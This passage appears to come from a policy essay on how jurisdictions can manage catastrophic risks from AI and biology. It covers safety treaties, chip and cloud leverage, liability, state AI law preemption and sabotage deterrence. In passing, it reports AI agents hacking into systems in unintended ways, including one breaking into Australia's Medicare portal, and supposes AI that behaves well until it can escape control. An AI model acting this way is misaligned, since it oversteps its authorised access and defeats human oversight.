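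Fatal accidents are so rare that one crash can skew even worldwide figures. By the UN agency's count, fatal accidents fell from 10 in 2024 to 4 in 2025, but deaths rose from 296 to 387 because one crash killed 260 people. The long decline in accidents also can't simply be credited to the audits. Airlines everywhere buy from a few manufacturers, so equipment that warns pilots of a mountain ahead also protects passengers in countries with weak regulators. Researchers could compare airlines flying the same aircraft before and after their governments failed a review, but few countries have enough accidents to give a clear answer.

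### Reactors that stay at home

The **Convention on Nuclear Safety** dates from 1994, eight years after Chernobyl. It requires governments to assess the safety of civil nuclear power stations, prepare for emergencies and give a regulator enough money and authority to do its job. The regulator must also be effectively separate from anyone who promotes nuclear power. Each government writes a report on itself, and other governments question it at a review meeting, normally every three years. The convention provides for no inspectors and no penalties. Other countries also can't put pressure on a reactor's operator by refusing it entry, as they can with an unsafe ship or aircraft.

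Japan belonged to the Convention on Nuclear Safety from the start. The convention required members to separate the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion, but Japan's regulator was part of the ministry that promoted it. Other governments asked Japan about this for years, yet the arrangement was still in place in 2011, when a tsunami led to three meltdowns at Fukushima.

The best evidence about laggards comes from old Soviet-designed reactors. Lithuania got most of its electricity from two Chernobyl-type reactors, and shut them in 2004 and 2009. Bulgaria and Slovakia also closed old reactors that could have kept running. All three wanted to join the European Union, which made the closures a condition of membership and helped pay for them. Armenia had joined the same nuclear safety convention as these countries and also had an old Soviet reactor. It had no prospect of EU membership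 and few other sources of power, and it kept the reactor running, with safety improvements that foreign donors helped fund.

Four countries are a small sample, and Armenia's energy shortage was an important difference. But the convention alone can't explain why three closed their reactors and one didn't, because it applied equally to all of them.

We can't tell from accident figures whether the convention works. Suppose each of 400 reactors has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a severe accident each year, which means one accident every 25 years on average. If the convention halved that risk, the average would be one every 50 years. The world has had one severe accident, at Fukushima, in the 30 years since the convention came into force. The chance of exactly one in that time is almost the same in both cases, about 36 per cent without the improvement and 33 per cent with it.

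Evidence from treaties in general is not very encouraging. Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 review by Steven Hoffman and others, *International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects*, and stress its finding that treaties tied to trade do much better. But the treaties that reliably worked were about trade and finance, which is not quite the same as using trade to penalize violations of a safety treaty. The review did also find signs that enforcement could help in other fields.

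### What could a careless country lose?

Minimum rules have worked best where careful countries control something that lax countries want, such as ports, landing rights or membership of the European Union. The threat of withholding it can replace the transfers discussed earlier. Country A, which needed a payment of 2 to accept the best common standard, would also have accepted it to avoid losing something worth more than 2.

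Enforcement is also easier when it benefits the country doing it. When French inspectors detain a leaking tanker, they protect French beaches even if no other country does the same. Keeping out a badly supervised airline protects the people who would have flown with it, though not passengers on its domestic flights. But an engineered virus can still spread to a country that has cut off trade with its source.

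With advanced AI, careful countries might withhold chips, cloud services or market access from careless ones. Chips are the closest equivalent to a port, because training the most capable models takes huge numbers of specialised chips that only a few companies can design and make. Refusing to sell them punishes a careless country and limits the dangerous work it can do, which gives the countries imposing the penalty some protection. But chips already delivered keep working, smugglers can move others, and better algorithms let developers do more with the chips they have.

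Cloud services, which let developers rent chips in somebody else's data centre, have an advantage here because the owner can cut off a customer at once, but the owner has to know what the customer is doing. Trager and colleagues suggested licensing data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, and models whose training takes more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. If each chip performs 400 trillion operations a second, 1,000 of them would reach 10²⁴ operations in about a month, but would need about eight years to reach 10²⁶, a common threshold in more recent proposals. A developer who wanted to reach 10²⁶ sooner would need many more chips. A data centre that large is harder to hide, but the developer could split the work among several owners who each see only part of it.

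Market access offers the weakest protection of the three. An inspector can see a ship, but a model is a file that people can copy, and a product may show no sign that AI helped design it. A company might also do its most dangerous work on a model it never sells. Losing a large market would still be a serious penalty for most companies.

Such penalties would probably work well against a small country that tried to attract developers with lax rules, because it would have to import nearly all its chips. A developer that threatened to take a project elsewhere would then have fewer places to go. The United States and China would be much harder to pressure, because the leading American companies design the chips and own much of the cloud, and China can make its own, less advanced chips.

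### What binds AI developers in late 2026?

The main American commitment is the **White House Accord on Super Intelligence**, which President Trump and six company leaders signed on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the leaders as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia. The accord calls for four layers of control:

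1. The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave during training and use, including risks from cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It should also ensure that they don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
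4. An independent committee of the board oversees all this work.

These are sensible requirements, and the one about hacking responds to real incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. But a company that ignored them would face no penalty comparable to having a ship detained. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding". TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) found no mention of penalties, and reported that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) reported that Amodei called it only "a start". The companies agreed to keep meeting to develop standards, and the text leaves open turning them into law. The accord binds no foreign developer, so even full compliance would not make it an international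 minimum rule.

The European Union's AI Act is binding on any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. It requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. Those duties began in August 2025. Under the act's timetable, the European Commission could impose fines from August 2026 of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This is the nearest thing AI has to port inspection, because a company that wants European customers has to meet European standards. But the act may not apply at all to an experimental model that a company tests only in America. The agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal was running on an unreleased model of this kind.

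China and the United States have begun to agree on which dangers are worst. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, identifies four concerns that recur in policy documents from several countries: cyberattacks on vital systems, help with biological or chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that their operators cannot control. In May, U.S. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists.

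Since then, the United States and China have mostly made agreements about communication. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* that September's summit in Washington ended without a formal AI agreement. The day after they wrote, both governments announced a channel for handling AI incidents and a dialogue in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). Officials also planned to use the dialogue to share testing methods (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). After the leaders met again in Shenzhen, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

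None of this sets a level of care that developers in both countries must meet, but it could make such a rule easier to agree on. Two governments that use similar tests can at least argue about the same results, and a working incident channel might help each notice when the other is slowing down.

The Strategic Foresight Group, a research organisation whose report prompted the opinion article, has proposed a global compact that would set international minimum rules for only the four gravest risks. The compact would apply to models that are trained with at least 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations and have capabilities well beyond earlier ones. Developers would test these models before release and report serious incidents within about 72 hours. The article cites existing or draft rules in South Korea, China and some American states that resemble parts of this plan. These rules are useful evidence that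 the requirements are practical, but governments that write similar rules at home may still refuse to let anyone else check them. The compact's main elements include no penalty for countries that stay out.

The American government also openly opposes global rules. At a summit in India in February 2026, its delegation presented the "rejection of global governance" as part of its AI policy, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). MeriTalk reported that the summit's declaration emphasised voluntary measures led by industry. Washington may therefore accept talks with Beijing about particular dangers while opposing an organisation with authority over both countries.

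### Certifying countries instead of companies

In 2023 Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization modelled on the shipping and aviation systems and on the body that audits countries' controls on money laundering. It would certify whole jurisdictions if they had adopted the international minimum standards and could enforce them on their own developers and data centres. Certified jurisdictions would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could refuse to sell them chips.

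Certifying countries has two advantages over certifying companies. A careless company couldn't avoid supervision by never applying for a certificate, because its government would lose certification if it left the company unsupervised. National regulators would also do most of the inspecting, so fewer foreigners would see trade secrets or learn how to build dangerous systems. A small country without enough experts could ask the organisation to monitor companies on its behalf.

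The proposal also addresses governments' reluctance to punish one another. In its stronger version, a country has to write the trade restrictions into its own law before it can be certified. The restrictions then apply to laggards by default, and a government that wants to spare one has to change its law and risk losing its own certificate. But if a very large market left, others might drop their restrictions too, and this version could collapse.

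Trager and colleagues limit their proposal to civilian AI because they expect agreements on military AI to take longer. They also acknowledge that the great powers' interests differ more over AI than they did over aviation or nuclear power, and that some governments might use inspections to spy on a rival's companies. A certificate for good supervision also would not limit the total amount of dangerous work.

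No such organisation exists. Ben Harack, who co-wrote the report, was still presenting it as a proposal in March 2024, in the talk *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification*. Governments already use some of the proposed tools separately. The European Union sets conditions for selling AI in its market, and the United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022. Port inspectors release a detained ship once its owner has fixed the defects, but the American restrictions were designed to hold back a rival, and China could not get them lifted just by supervising its developers well.

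## What can protect other jurisdictions without a common rule?

A country that fears its neighbour's laboratory can act without a treaty. It can pay the neighbour to close the laboratory, claim compensation for any damage, or refuse to buy from companies that take the risk. It can also protect its own people, or threaten to wreck the project. These measures all leave governments free to write their own rules.

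### Paying the neighbour to stop

The economist Ronald Coase made the best-known argument for bargaining over spillovers in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). In his main example, a rancher's cattle stray onto a neighbouring farmer's land and trample the crops. Suppose the damage is $80 a year, and a fence would cost $50 a year. If the law makes the rancher pay for the damage, he will build the fence to avoid paying the $80. If he owes nothing, the farmer can offer him between $50 and $80 a year to build it. The law determines who pays for the fence, but it gets built either way, as long as both know their rights and bargaining costs nothing.

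The same reasoning applies to the earlier project that left its host 5 better off and cost the other nineteen jurisdictions 95 between them. If the host has a right to go ahead, the others can pay it anything from 5 to 95 to stop. If they have a right to be safe, the host would have to pay them 95 to gain 5, so it would give up the project.

Bargaining can succeed even when persuasion fails. Suppose the host thinks the harm is only a twentieth as likely as the others do. It will put its own expected harm at 0.25 and want 9.75 to abandon the project. The others still expect to lose 95, so they should be glad to pay.

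But bargaining is rarely free, and Coase spent much of the article on what happens when it isn't. Each of the nineteen countries stands to lose only 5, and even a host that agrees about the danger wants more than that to stop, so no country will pay alone. Each would also rather leave the payment to the others. If they do buy off one host, the developer can go to the next. They also have to check that the host has really stopped, and a secret laboratory is harder to check than a fence.

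Governments do sometimes make such deals. French potash mines in Alsace dumped huge amounts of salt into the Rhine, which harmed Dutch waterworks and greenhouse growers. In 1976 France, Germany, Switzerland and the Netherlands agreed to share the cost of reducing it. The Dutch, who were furthest downstream, took on the largest share, 34 per cent, and France paid 30 per cent. Although the deal involved four rich neighbours and one main source of salt, it took nine years to come into force, largely because people in Alsace objected to the plan to inject the salt underground.

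### Making the polluter pay

The most famous case of one country paying for damage its smoke caused in another began at a lead and zinc smelter in Trail, British Columbia, about seven miles north of the American border. In the 1920s the smelter's owner built two chimneys more than 400 feet tall and greatly increased output. Sulphur dioxide drifted down the Columbia valley and damaged crops and trees in Washington State. The company tried to settle with the farmers, but Washington restricted foreign ownership of land, which made it hard to buy the farms or the right to send smoke over them.

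The two governments took over the dispute. Canada agreed to pay $350,000 for damage up to 1932, and a tribunal later awarded another $78,000. In its final decision in 1941, the tribunal ruled that no state may let people use its territory in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, if there is "clear and convincing evidence" of the injury. There was little international law on air pollution, so the tribunal drew on American cases between states, including Georgia's complaint about the Tennessee copper smelters. It also set limits on the smelter's emissions that varied with the weather and the growing season.

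Liability was easier to establish in this case than it would be for a pandemic. There was one large source, the damage built up over years, and scientists could measure the gas on both sides of the border. Canada had also accepted the tribunal's authority. By contrast, scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about whether Covid came from an animal or a laboratory. A country that sued over the next pandemic might never find clear and convincing evidence of where it began, especially if the government responsible controlled the records.

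The principle has since become a general duty to prevent serious harm across borders. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations' highest court, applied it to climate change in an opinion that the General Assembly had requested after a campaign by Vanuatu, a Pacific island state. The judges held unanimously that governments must use "all means at their disposal" to prevent activities under their control from causing significant harm to the climate. This is a duty of due diligence, so a government that takes proper care does not break it even if harm occurs. But a government can break it by failing to regulate private companies. A government that breaks the duty may have to stop the wrongful conduct and compensate injured countries that can show a sufficiently direct link between the conduct and their losses.

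The opinion has two features that suit rare disasters. The judges said that the care a government owes depends on how severe the possible harm is, as well as how likely. They also treated the duty as one that every state has an interest in enforcing, so a country might be able to complain before it suffers any damage. The UN's International Law Commission had gone further in draft articles of 2001, which governments have never turned into a treaty. The articles expressly cover activities with a low probability of causing disastrous harm. They say a government should assess such an activity before authorising it, then notify and consult the countries at risk.

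The ICJ's advisory opinion is not binding, and the court can decide a dispute between states only if both accept its jurisdiction. Of the five permanent members of the Security Council, only Britain has given general consent in advance. The opinion also leaves open how much care is enough for an experiment whose risks experts dispute. A host that licensed a laboratory after a careful but mistaken review could argue that it had met its duty.

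### When the damage is more than anyone can pay

Liability is supposed to prevent accidents as well as compensate the victims, because a company that must pay for damage has reason to avoid it. The legal economist Steven Shavell explained in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) why this fails when the damage exceeds what the wrongdoer owns. Suppose a company spends *x* on precautions, the chance of an accident is *p(x)*, the harm would be *h*, and the company's assets are *y*. Society wants it to minimise

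*x + p(x)h*,

but if *h* is larger than *y*, the company will minimise

*x + p(x)y*,

because it can't lose more than it has.

Suppose a company worth $10 billion runs a laboratory that could cause a pandemic costing $1 trillion. A precaution costing $50 million a year would cut the annual chance of such a pandemic from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. It would prevent $500 million of expected harm a year, ten times its cost. But the company can lose no more than the $10 billion it is worth. The precaution would reduce its own expected losses by only $5 million a year, so the company won't buy it. This company would pay for a precaution out of self-interest only if it prevented at least a hundred times its cost in expected harm.

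A pandemic can cost much more than a trillion dollars. In 2020 the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated that Covid would cost the United States alone about $16 trillion, including the value of lost lives and health. Governments can pay more than companies can, but hardly any could pay that much. And if a disaster killed everyone, there would be no courts to award damages.

Unlimited liability doesn't help much. Japan's nuclear operators had faced it for decades before the Fukushima disaster, but the plant's owner, Tepco, could not pay, and the government had to rescue it and take control. Compulsory insurance can do better, because insurers will charge careless clients more. If the company in the example had to buy $100 billion of cover, the precaution would save about $50 million a year in expected claims, just enough to pay for it. But insurers are reluctant to offer so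 much cover for a danger they can't price, and many excluded infectious diseases from commercial policies after Covid.

The law professor Gabriel Weil has suggested that when an AI system causes a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts could award extra damages to reflect the risk the company took. The company would then pay while it still had the money and people were still alive to receive it. This would work only for dangers that cause small accidents first, which excludes an AI system that behaves well until it is powerful enough to escape.

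In an earlier article, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell compared liability with safety rules imposed in advance. Liability works better when the company knows more about the risk than the regulator does, which is often true of AI developers. Rules work better when the company couldn't pay for the damage, or when victims would have trouble identifying the company responsible. Both problems are likely in a catastrophe, so liability works better alongside safety rules than in place of them.

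### Rules that travel with the product

A jurisdiction with many customers can influence foreign companies without suing anyone. The law professor Anu Bradford called this the Brussels effect, in a 2012 article and a 2020 book, because the European Union does it so often. She argued that a jurisdiction can set the rule for companies everywhere if five conditions hold. It needs a large market, officials able to write and enforce rules, and the political will to make those rules strict. It must also regulate something that can't easily move away, such as sales to its own residents. And companies must find it impractical or too expensive to make a separate version for other markets.

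The fourth condition partly addresses the problem of developers moving to laxer countries, because when a company moves its engineers from Paris to Dubai, its French customers stay in France.

The fifth condition explains why some European rules spread and others don't. When the EU required phones to use a common charging port, Apple changed the port on new iPhones worldwide, because making two kinds of phone would have been inconvenient. When the EU made Apple allow rival app stores, Apple at first did so only in the EU, because it could make that change in software. Suppose a company would spend $1 billion to meet a strict standard in Europe alone, plus the cost of running two versions, or $1.2 billion to meet it everywhere. It will meet the standard everywhere if running two versions costs more than $200 million. Otherwise, it will sell a laxer version outside Europe.

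For AI, rules about training are more likely to spread than rules about what a chatbot may say. Training a leading model takes months and a lot of money, so a company will avoid doing it twice, but it can easily filter only the answers it gives Europeans. Bradford's argument therefore gives some hope that European rules can protect other jurisdictions at the training stage, when developers first create dangerous capabilities, as long as those developers intend to sell the model in Europe.

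A virus laboratory or a military AI project may have no customers to lose. A company can also give up a market rather than follow its rules. And if the large market relaxes its rules, companies everywhere can lower their standards too, because no other country has promised to maintain the original standard.

### The American fight over state AI laws

California can influence companies across the United States in the same way, and some AI investors and free-market groups want Congress to stop it. They argue that a state is no longer a laboratory, in Brandeis's sense, if its rules govern everyone. *Strangling AI, One State at a Time* (Nicastro, 2025) quotes Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology think tank: "Once the fumes escape the hood, it's no longer an experiment." In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*, Thierer (2025) made a similar argument about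 California and New York. He asked Congress to override state rules on the most advanced models but let states punish harmful uses of AI within their borders.

Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) warn in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that the cost of audits and impact assessments falls most heavily on start-ups without lawyers. They add that one Californian bill could have applied to a developer in Washington State that did no business in California. They wrote the paper for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar, argues in The Regulatory Review's *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy* that developers cannot train a separate model for each state, so a state that regulates training regulates it for the whole country.

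The Supreme Court considered a similar complaint in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) and upheld California's ban on the sale of pork from cruelly confined pigs, wherever farmers raised them. As Perault and Ramaswamy explain, the majority stressed that farmers could raise all their pigs to California's standard, keep a separate herd for California, or stop selling there. Four justices thought the burden on other states was more serious, citing an estimated cost increase of 9.2 per cent. If a rule concerns training, an AI developer has no equivalent of the separate herd, but it can still leave the market. Leaving is harder for a developer that publishes its weights, since anyone can use the model in California. *The Obstruction Doctrine* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a different constitutional test, based partly on a 1925 case in which Brandeis himself wrote the opinion striking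 down a state's refusal to license an interstate bus line.

Defenders of state laws reply that Congress has left a gap. In *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*, Sanders and Schneier (2025) argue that states act faster and are closer to their residents. They add that makers of cars, toys and drugs have long dealt with differing local rules, and that AI companies already comply with stricter ones in Europe. The sponsor of New York's AI safety bill said it would protect people in the "city, state, country, and world". Frazier reads this as an admission that New York is legislating for people who can't vote there. The same objection applies to a state that permits a dangerous model, because the people it endangers elsewhere can't vote in that state.

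Both sides are complaining about spillovers, since a strict state imposes compliance costs on outsiders and a lax one exposes them to danger. Suppose a rule would cost the country $100 million a year and prevent $300 million of expected harm, with both spread evenly across the population. California, with about 12 per cent of Americans, would pay $12 million and avoid $36 million of harm. It would adopt the rule out of self-interest, and the country would gain too. If the rule instead cost $300 million and prevented $100 million of harm, California would reject it.

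States make mistakes when their share of a rule's costs differs from their share of its benefits. A state with 3 per cent of the population and no AI industry might get 3 per cent of the benefits but bear only 1 per cent of the costs. It would then accept rules that cost the country up to three times what they were worth. California has many of the leading developers, so it might bear 40 per cent of the costs and get 12 per cent of the benefits, which should make its rules too lax. The complaint that states export the costs of their rules is therefore weakest against California, the example its supporters use most often, at least if Californian politicians care about local jobs and taxes.

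The two spillovers also differ in how easily Congress can undo them. Less than a month after Vermont's law requiring labels on genetically modified food took effect, President Obama signed a weaker national rule that replaced it, according to *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, a history published by the Carnegie Endowment (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025). Congress can't recall a virus or a published model. Strict rules can also do permanent harm if they delay a medicine that would have saved lives, but such a delay is unlikely to be as bad as a catastrophe.

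Vermont's experience also fits a pattern that Fu and Phillips-Robins found: when Congress preempts, or overrides, state laws, it usually puts a federal rule in their place. Congress created a national aviation agency in 1958 after fatal collisions between military and civilian aircraft. In 1967 it overrode state limits on car emissions but let California seek permission to keep its own, so manufacturers had two standards to meet instead of fifty. In September 2025 Fu and Phillips-Robins thought that conflicting AI laws had not yet caused the chaos that people feared, but that the case for national rules was strongest for the development of advanced models.

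As of December 2026, Congress has passed no law that preempts state AI rules in general. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in 2025 to remove the House's ten-year moratorium on such rules, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on National AI Policy Framework* (2025). President Trump then ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court, but the order does not itself cancel any of them, according to Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* (2026). Colorado replaced its broad AI law with a milder one in May, before any court had ruled on suits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports. Other states have continued to legislate.

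The leading proposal in the House is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, it would require the largest developers to publish safety plans and undergo outside audits, and would let the Commerce Secretary suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. In return, states could not add their own duties on transparency, audits or incident reports for catastrophic risks. A critic complained in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that an earlier draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". In November Trahan called instead for a federal floor, which would let stricter state laws stand. Broadband Breakfast points out that someone would then have to decide which state laws are stricter.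 Companies would also still face the higher costs that Thierer and Andreessen Horowitz complain about.

### Protection that needs nobody's permission

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed in *My techno-optimism* (2023) speeding up technologies that protect people. He called this d/acc, where "acc" stands for acceleration and *d* for "defensive" and "decentralised", among other things. Part of his argument is that people need a powerful authority to protect them from one another when attacking is easy, whereas small communities can live as they like when defending is easy. He gave the example of Switzerland, whose mountains helped its people keep their independence and unusually local government.

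His list includes cleaner indoor air, early detection of new diseases, faster vaccines and software that can be mathematically proven free of certain flaws. Many of these protect the country that pays for them even if its neighbours do nothing. Countries can also adopt them without settling whose estimate of the danger is right, because clean air helps against a virus whether it came from a bat or a laboratory.

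If each infected person infects three others on average, an epidemic grows until something cuts transmission by two thirds. Air filters and ultraviolet lamps that halved transmission would reduce the number from 3 to 1.5, so the epidemic would still grow, but more slowly. Masks or a partly effective vaccine that cut the remaining transmission by a third would bring the number to 1 and stop the growth. A person with measles infects 12 or more others where nobody is immune, so halving transmission would leave at least 6. An engineered virus might spread as easily as measles, and a country would then need several strong defences at once.

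Defences would also have to be in place before an attack. A defender may have to refit millions of buildings to stop an attacker who needs to find only one weakness, and a government that has never seen an engineered pandemic will find it hard to justify the cost. Some protective research is itself dangerous. Scientists may want to work with a deadly virus to make a vaccine against it, and a tool that finds flaws in software helps attackers as well as the software's owners.

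Some dangers may be too hard to defend against. In 2024 a group of 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* about mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. Immune systems might fail to recognise them, and they could infect animals and plants as well as people. Air filters can protect people inside a hospital but not the animals and plants in a forest. A defence against an AI system far more capable than its makers might also fail, because the system would look for ways around it.

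In a follow-up post in January 2025, Buterin discussed what to do about this last danger if defence and liability were not enough. He suggested fitting the chips used for large-scale AI with hardware that needs weekly permission from several international bodies to keep running. In an emergency, those bodies could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two to give people time to prepare. Such a pause would in effect be a drastic common rule, although Buterin had set out to avoid central control.

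### Threatening to wreck a rival's project

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued that powerful states can restrain each other with the threat of sabotage. A state that saw a rival close to building an AI system that could dominate it, or escape everyone's control, would have good reason to sabotage the project. It could start by spying and then secretly spoil the training. If that failed, it could attack the data centre's power supply or bomb the building. Knowing this, each state should hesitate to build such a system. They named the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and thought it already described the great powers' position.

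The threat of sabotage can restrain a government even when argument fails. If Washington sincerely believes its system is safe, a warning from Beijing won't change its mind, but it might still hold back to avoid losing a $50 billion data centre. Sabotage could also ease the fear that drives the race Tan describes, because a state that could stop its rival half the time would have more reason to wait.

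The threat has to be credible. Suppose a project costs 20 and would be worth 100 if it succeeded. A rival has a chance *q* of discovering it in time and a chance *s* of stopping it once discovered. The project is worth starting if

*(1 − qs) × 100 > 20*,

so the rival deters it only if *qs* is at least 80 per cent. Chances of 80 per cent for each are not enough, because together they stop the project only 64 per cent of the time. Both would need to be about 90 per cent, unless the rival could also inflict some further punishment.

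Detection may be the weaker part. Satellites can find a large data centre but can't show what it is training. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold has argued that a state watching chips and buildings could miss a better algorithm that achieved the same result with far less computing power. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied that deterrence doesn't require perfect information, and that big AI projects employ many people who leak information. Such leaks are plausible at a company in California, but perhaps less so in a military programme. Sabotage also has to come early, because once a model is finished, its developers can copy it to other sites, where it would survive the destruction of the original data centre.

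False alarms could start a war. If each of ten large data centres had a 5 per cent chance a year of looking like a forbidden project when it wasn't one, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be about 40 per cent. A cyberattack in response might only ruin a training run, but a missile strike on American or Chinese soil would be far more dangerous. The RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr doubted that governments would risk such a strike over a project whose results nobody could predict. Under nuclear deterrence, a state retaliates after an attack that everyone can see, but to stop a forbidden project it would have to strike first, based on a forecast.

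Past sabotage has had mixed results. The Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq moved its nuclear work into a larger secret programme, according to the historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer. An AI developer that expected an attack might likewise hide its computers or put them underground.

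This protection is also available only to states strong enough to make the threat. Kenya can't bomb a data centre in Texas, though Kenyans would share the consequences of an AI disaster there. Among the states that can make the threat, the most fearful would have a veto, just as it would under a rule of unanimity.

Hendrycks and his co-authors proposed ways to make the threats less dangerous. Governments could tell each other in advance what they would attack and why, build data centres away from cities, and let inspectors confirm what a project was for. The United States and the Soviet Union took a similar step in 1972, when they promised not to interfere with the satellites each used to check that the other was keeping their arms-control agreements.

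## What is lost when every jurisdiction follows one rule?

Bargains, lawsuits and threats all leave governments free to make different rules, and that freedom is valuable when nobody knows which rule is right. From 1957 a West German company sold thalidomide as a safe sedative, and pregnant women in dozens of countries took it for morning sickness. More than 10,000 of their children had severe birth defects. The drug harmed very few American children, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve it until the manufacturer supplied better evidence. A world regulator that shared the West German view would have exposed many more American children to the drug.

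Suppose each of twenty jurisdictions has a 20 per cent chance of choosing the wrong rule. If they choose independently, about four will be wrong, and those four can see better results in the other sixteen. If one authority with the same chance of error decides for everyone, the average number of jurisdictions with the wrong rule is still four, but that average comes from a 20 per cent chance that all twenty are wrong at once. In that case, none of them can see better results elsewhere.

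A mistake shared by every jurisdiction can also last a long time. A 1961 treaty put cannabis among the drugs with the least recognised medical value. It stayed there until 2020, when a United Nations commission, on the advice of the World Health Organization, voted 27 to 25 to move it out of that group. The treaty had left countries some room to allow medical use, and by 2020 Canada, the Netherlands and many American states had years of evidence from doing so. Much of that evidence would not have existed under a stricter treaty.

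In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, Thierer (2023) makes a similar case against a worldwide AI regulator. He argues that sweeping controls would stop people from learning by trial and error, and could create new dangers by blocking inventions that would have protected people. He cites engineer J. Storrs Hall's claim that regulation "clobbered the learning curve" for nuclear power and advanced aviation in the United States. Engineers learn how to make a new kind of reactor cheaper or safer by building it.

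Thierer also quotes Nick Bostrom's reply that humanity can't approach existential risks by trial and error, since nobody would be left to learn from the error. He partly accepts this, and thinks some precautionary regulation may be necessary for autonomous weapons, whose risks he calls "tangible, irreversible and catastrophic". He and Bostrom therefore disagree mainly about how many technologies need such regulation, and about whether a global authority could control them. Thierer expects many countries to refuse or cheat, and prefers constant dialogue and informal agreements.

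His support for overriding state AI rules, which he repeats on the blog Technology Liberation Front, is harder to reconcile with a defence of competing jurisdictions. The two positions are consistent if his aim is fewer restrictions. But if the federal rules proved too lax, no American state could show what a stricter rule would have done.

### How Europe's divisions protected new ideas

Political division can also protect people whose ideas the authorities dislike. The economic historian Joel Mokyr thinks this helped make Europe rich. In *Mobility, Creativity, and Technological Development* (2005), he argues that by the late seventeenth century Europe had a fairly free market in ideas because original thinkers could move around the continent and no single ruler could control them. They also wrote for an international public, so a writer who fled abroad kept his readers. Galileo couldn't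 flee after the Inquisition confined him to his house, but a printer in Leiden published his last great book in 1638.

Mokyr traces the idea to David Hume and Immanuel Kant. Hume thought that rivalry between neighbouring states made each examine the others' art and learning critically. Kant thought that no state could neglect its own civilisation without losing power to the rest. Mokyr doesn't think the outcome was inevitable. In a passage from *A Culture of Growth* that appears in *Mokyr on Enlightenment* (2017), he writes that "fairly minor rewrites of history" could have put Europe under a Catholic regime hostile to new ideas.

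Cabello (2026), in *Divided into progress!*, tests the theory on European cities between 1100 and 1900, using biographical records to count the artists and intellectuals in each city relative to its population. This measure is rough because the records over-represent people whom later generations chose to remember. In times of religious peace, creativity grew faster in cities surrounded by many small states. In times of conflict it declined less there, presumably because persecution was less effective. These cities also later had more universities and more religious diversity. Cabello also studies the Habsburg ruler Charles V, who gained much of Europe through an accident of inheritance. Creativity slowed afterwards, but religious conflict intensified at the same time, so it is hard to say how much of the slowdown came from the size of the empire.

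Political division did harm, mostly through wars, and Mokyr acknowledges in a column for VoxEU that the harm was substantial. In Kant's account, every state keeps up with the others for fear of losing power. The same fear drives governments to race for dangerous technology.

Another drawback of the freedom that saved Galileo's book is that rulers could not have suppressed a deadly idea either, because it too could have been published elsewhere. The Dutch edition of his book on motion harmed nobody in Florence. If the manuscript had explained how to make smallpox more contagious, publishing it in Leiden would have endangered Florence too.

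### Regulators who copy one another

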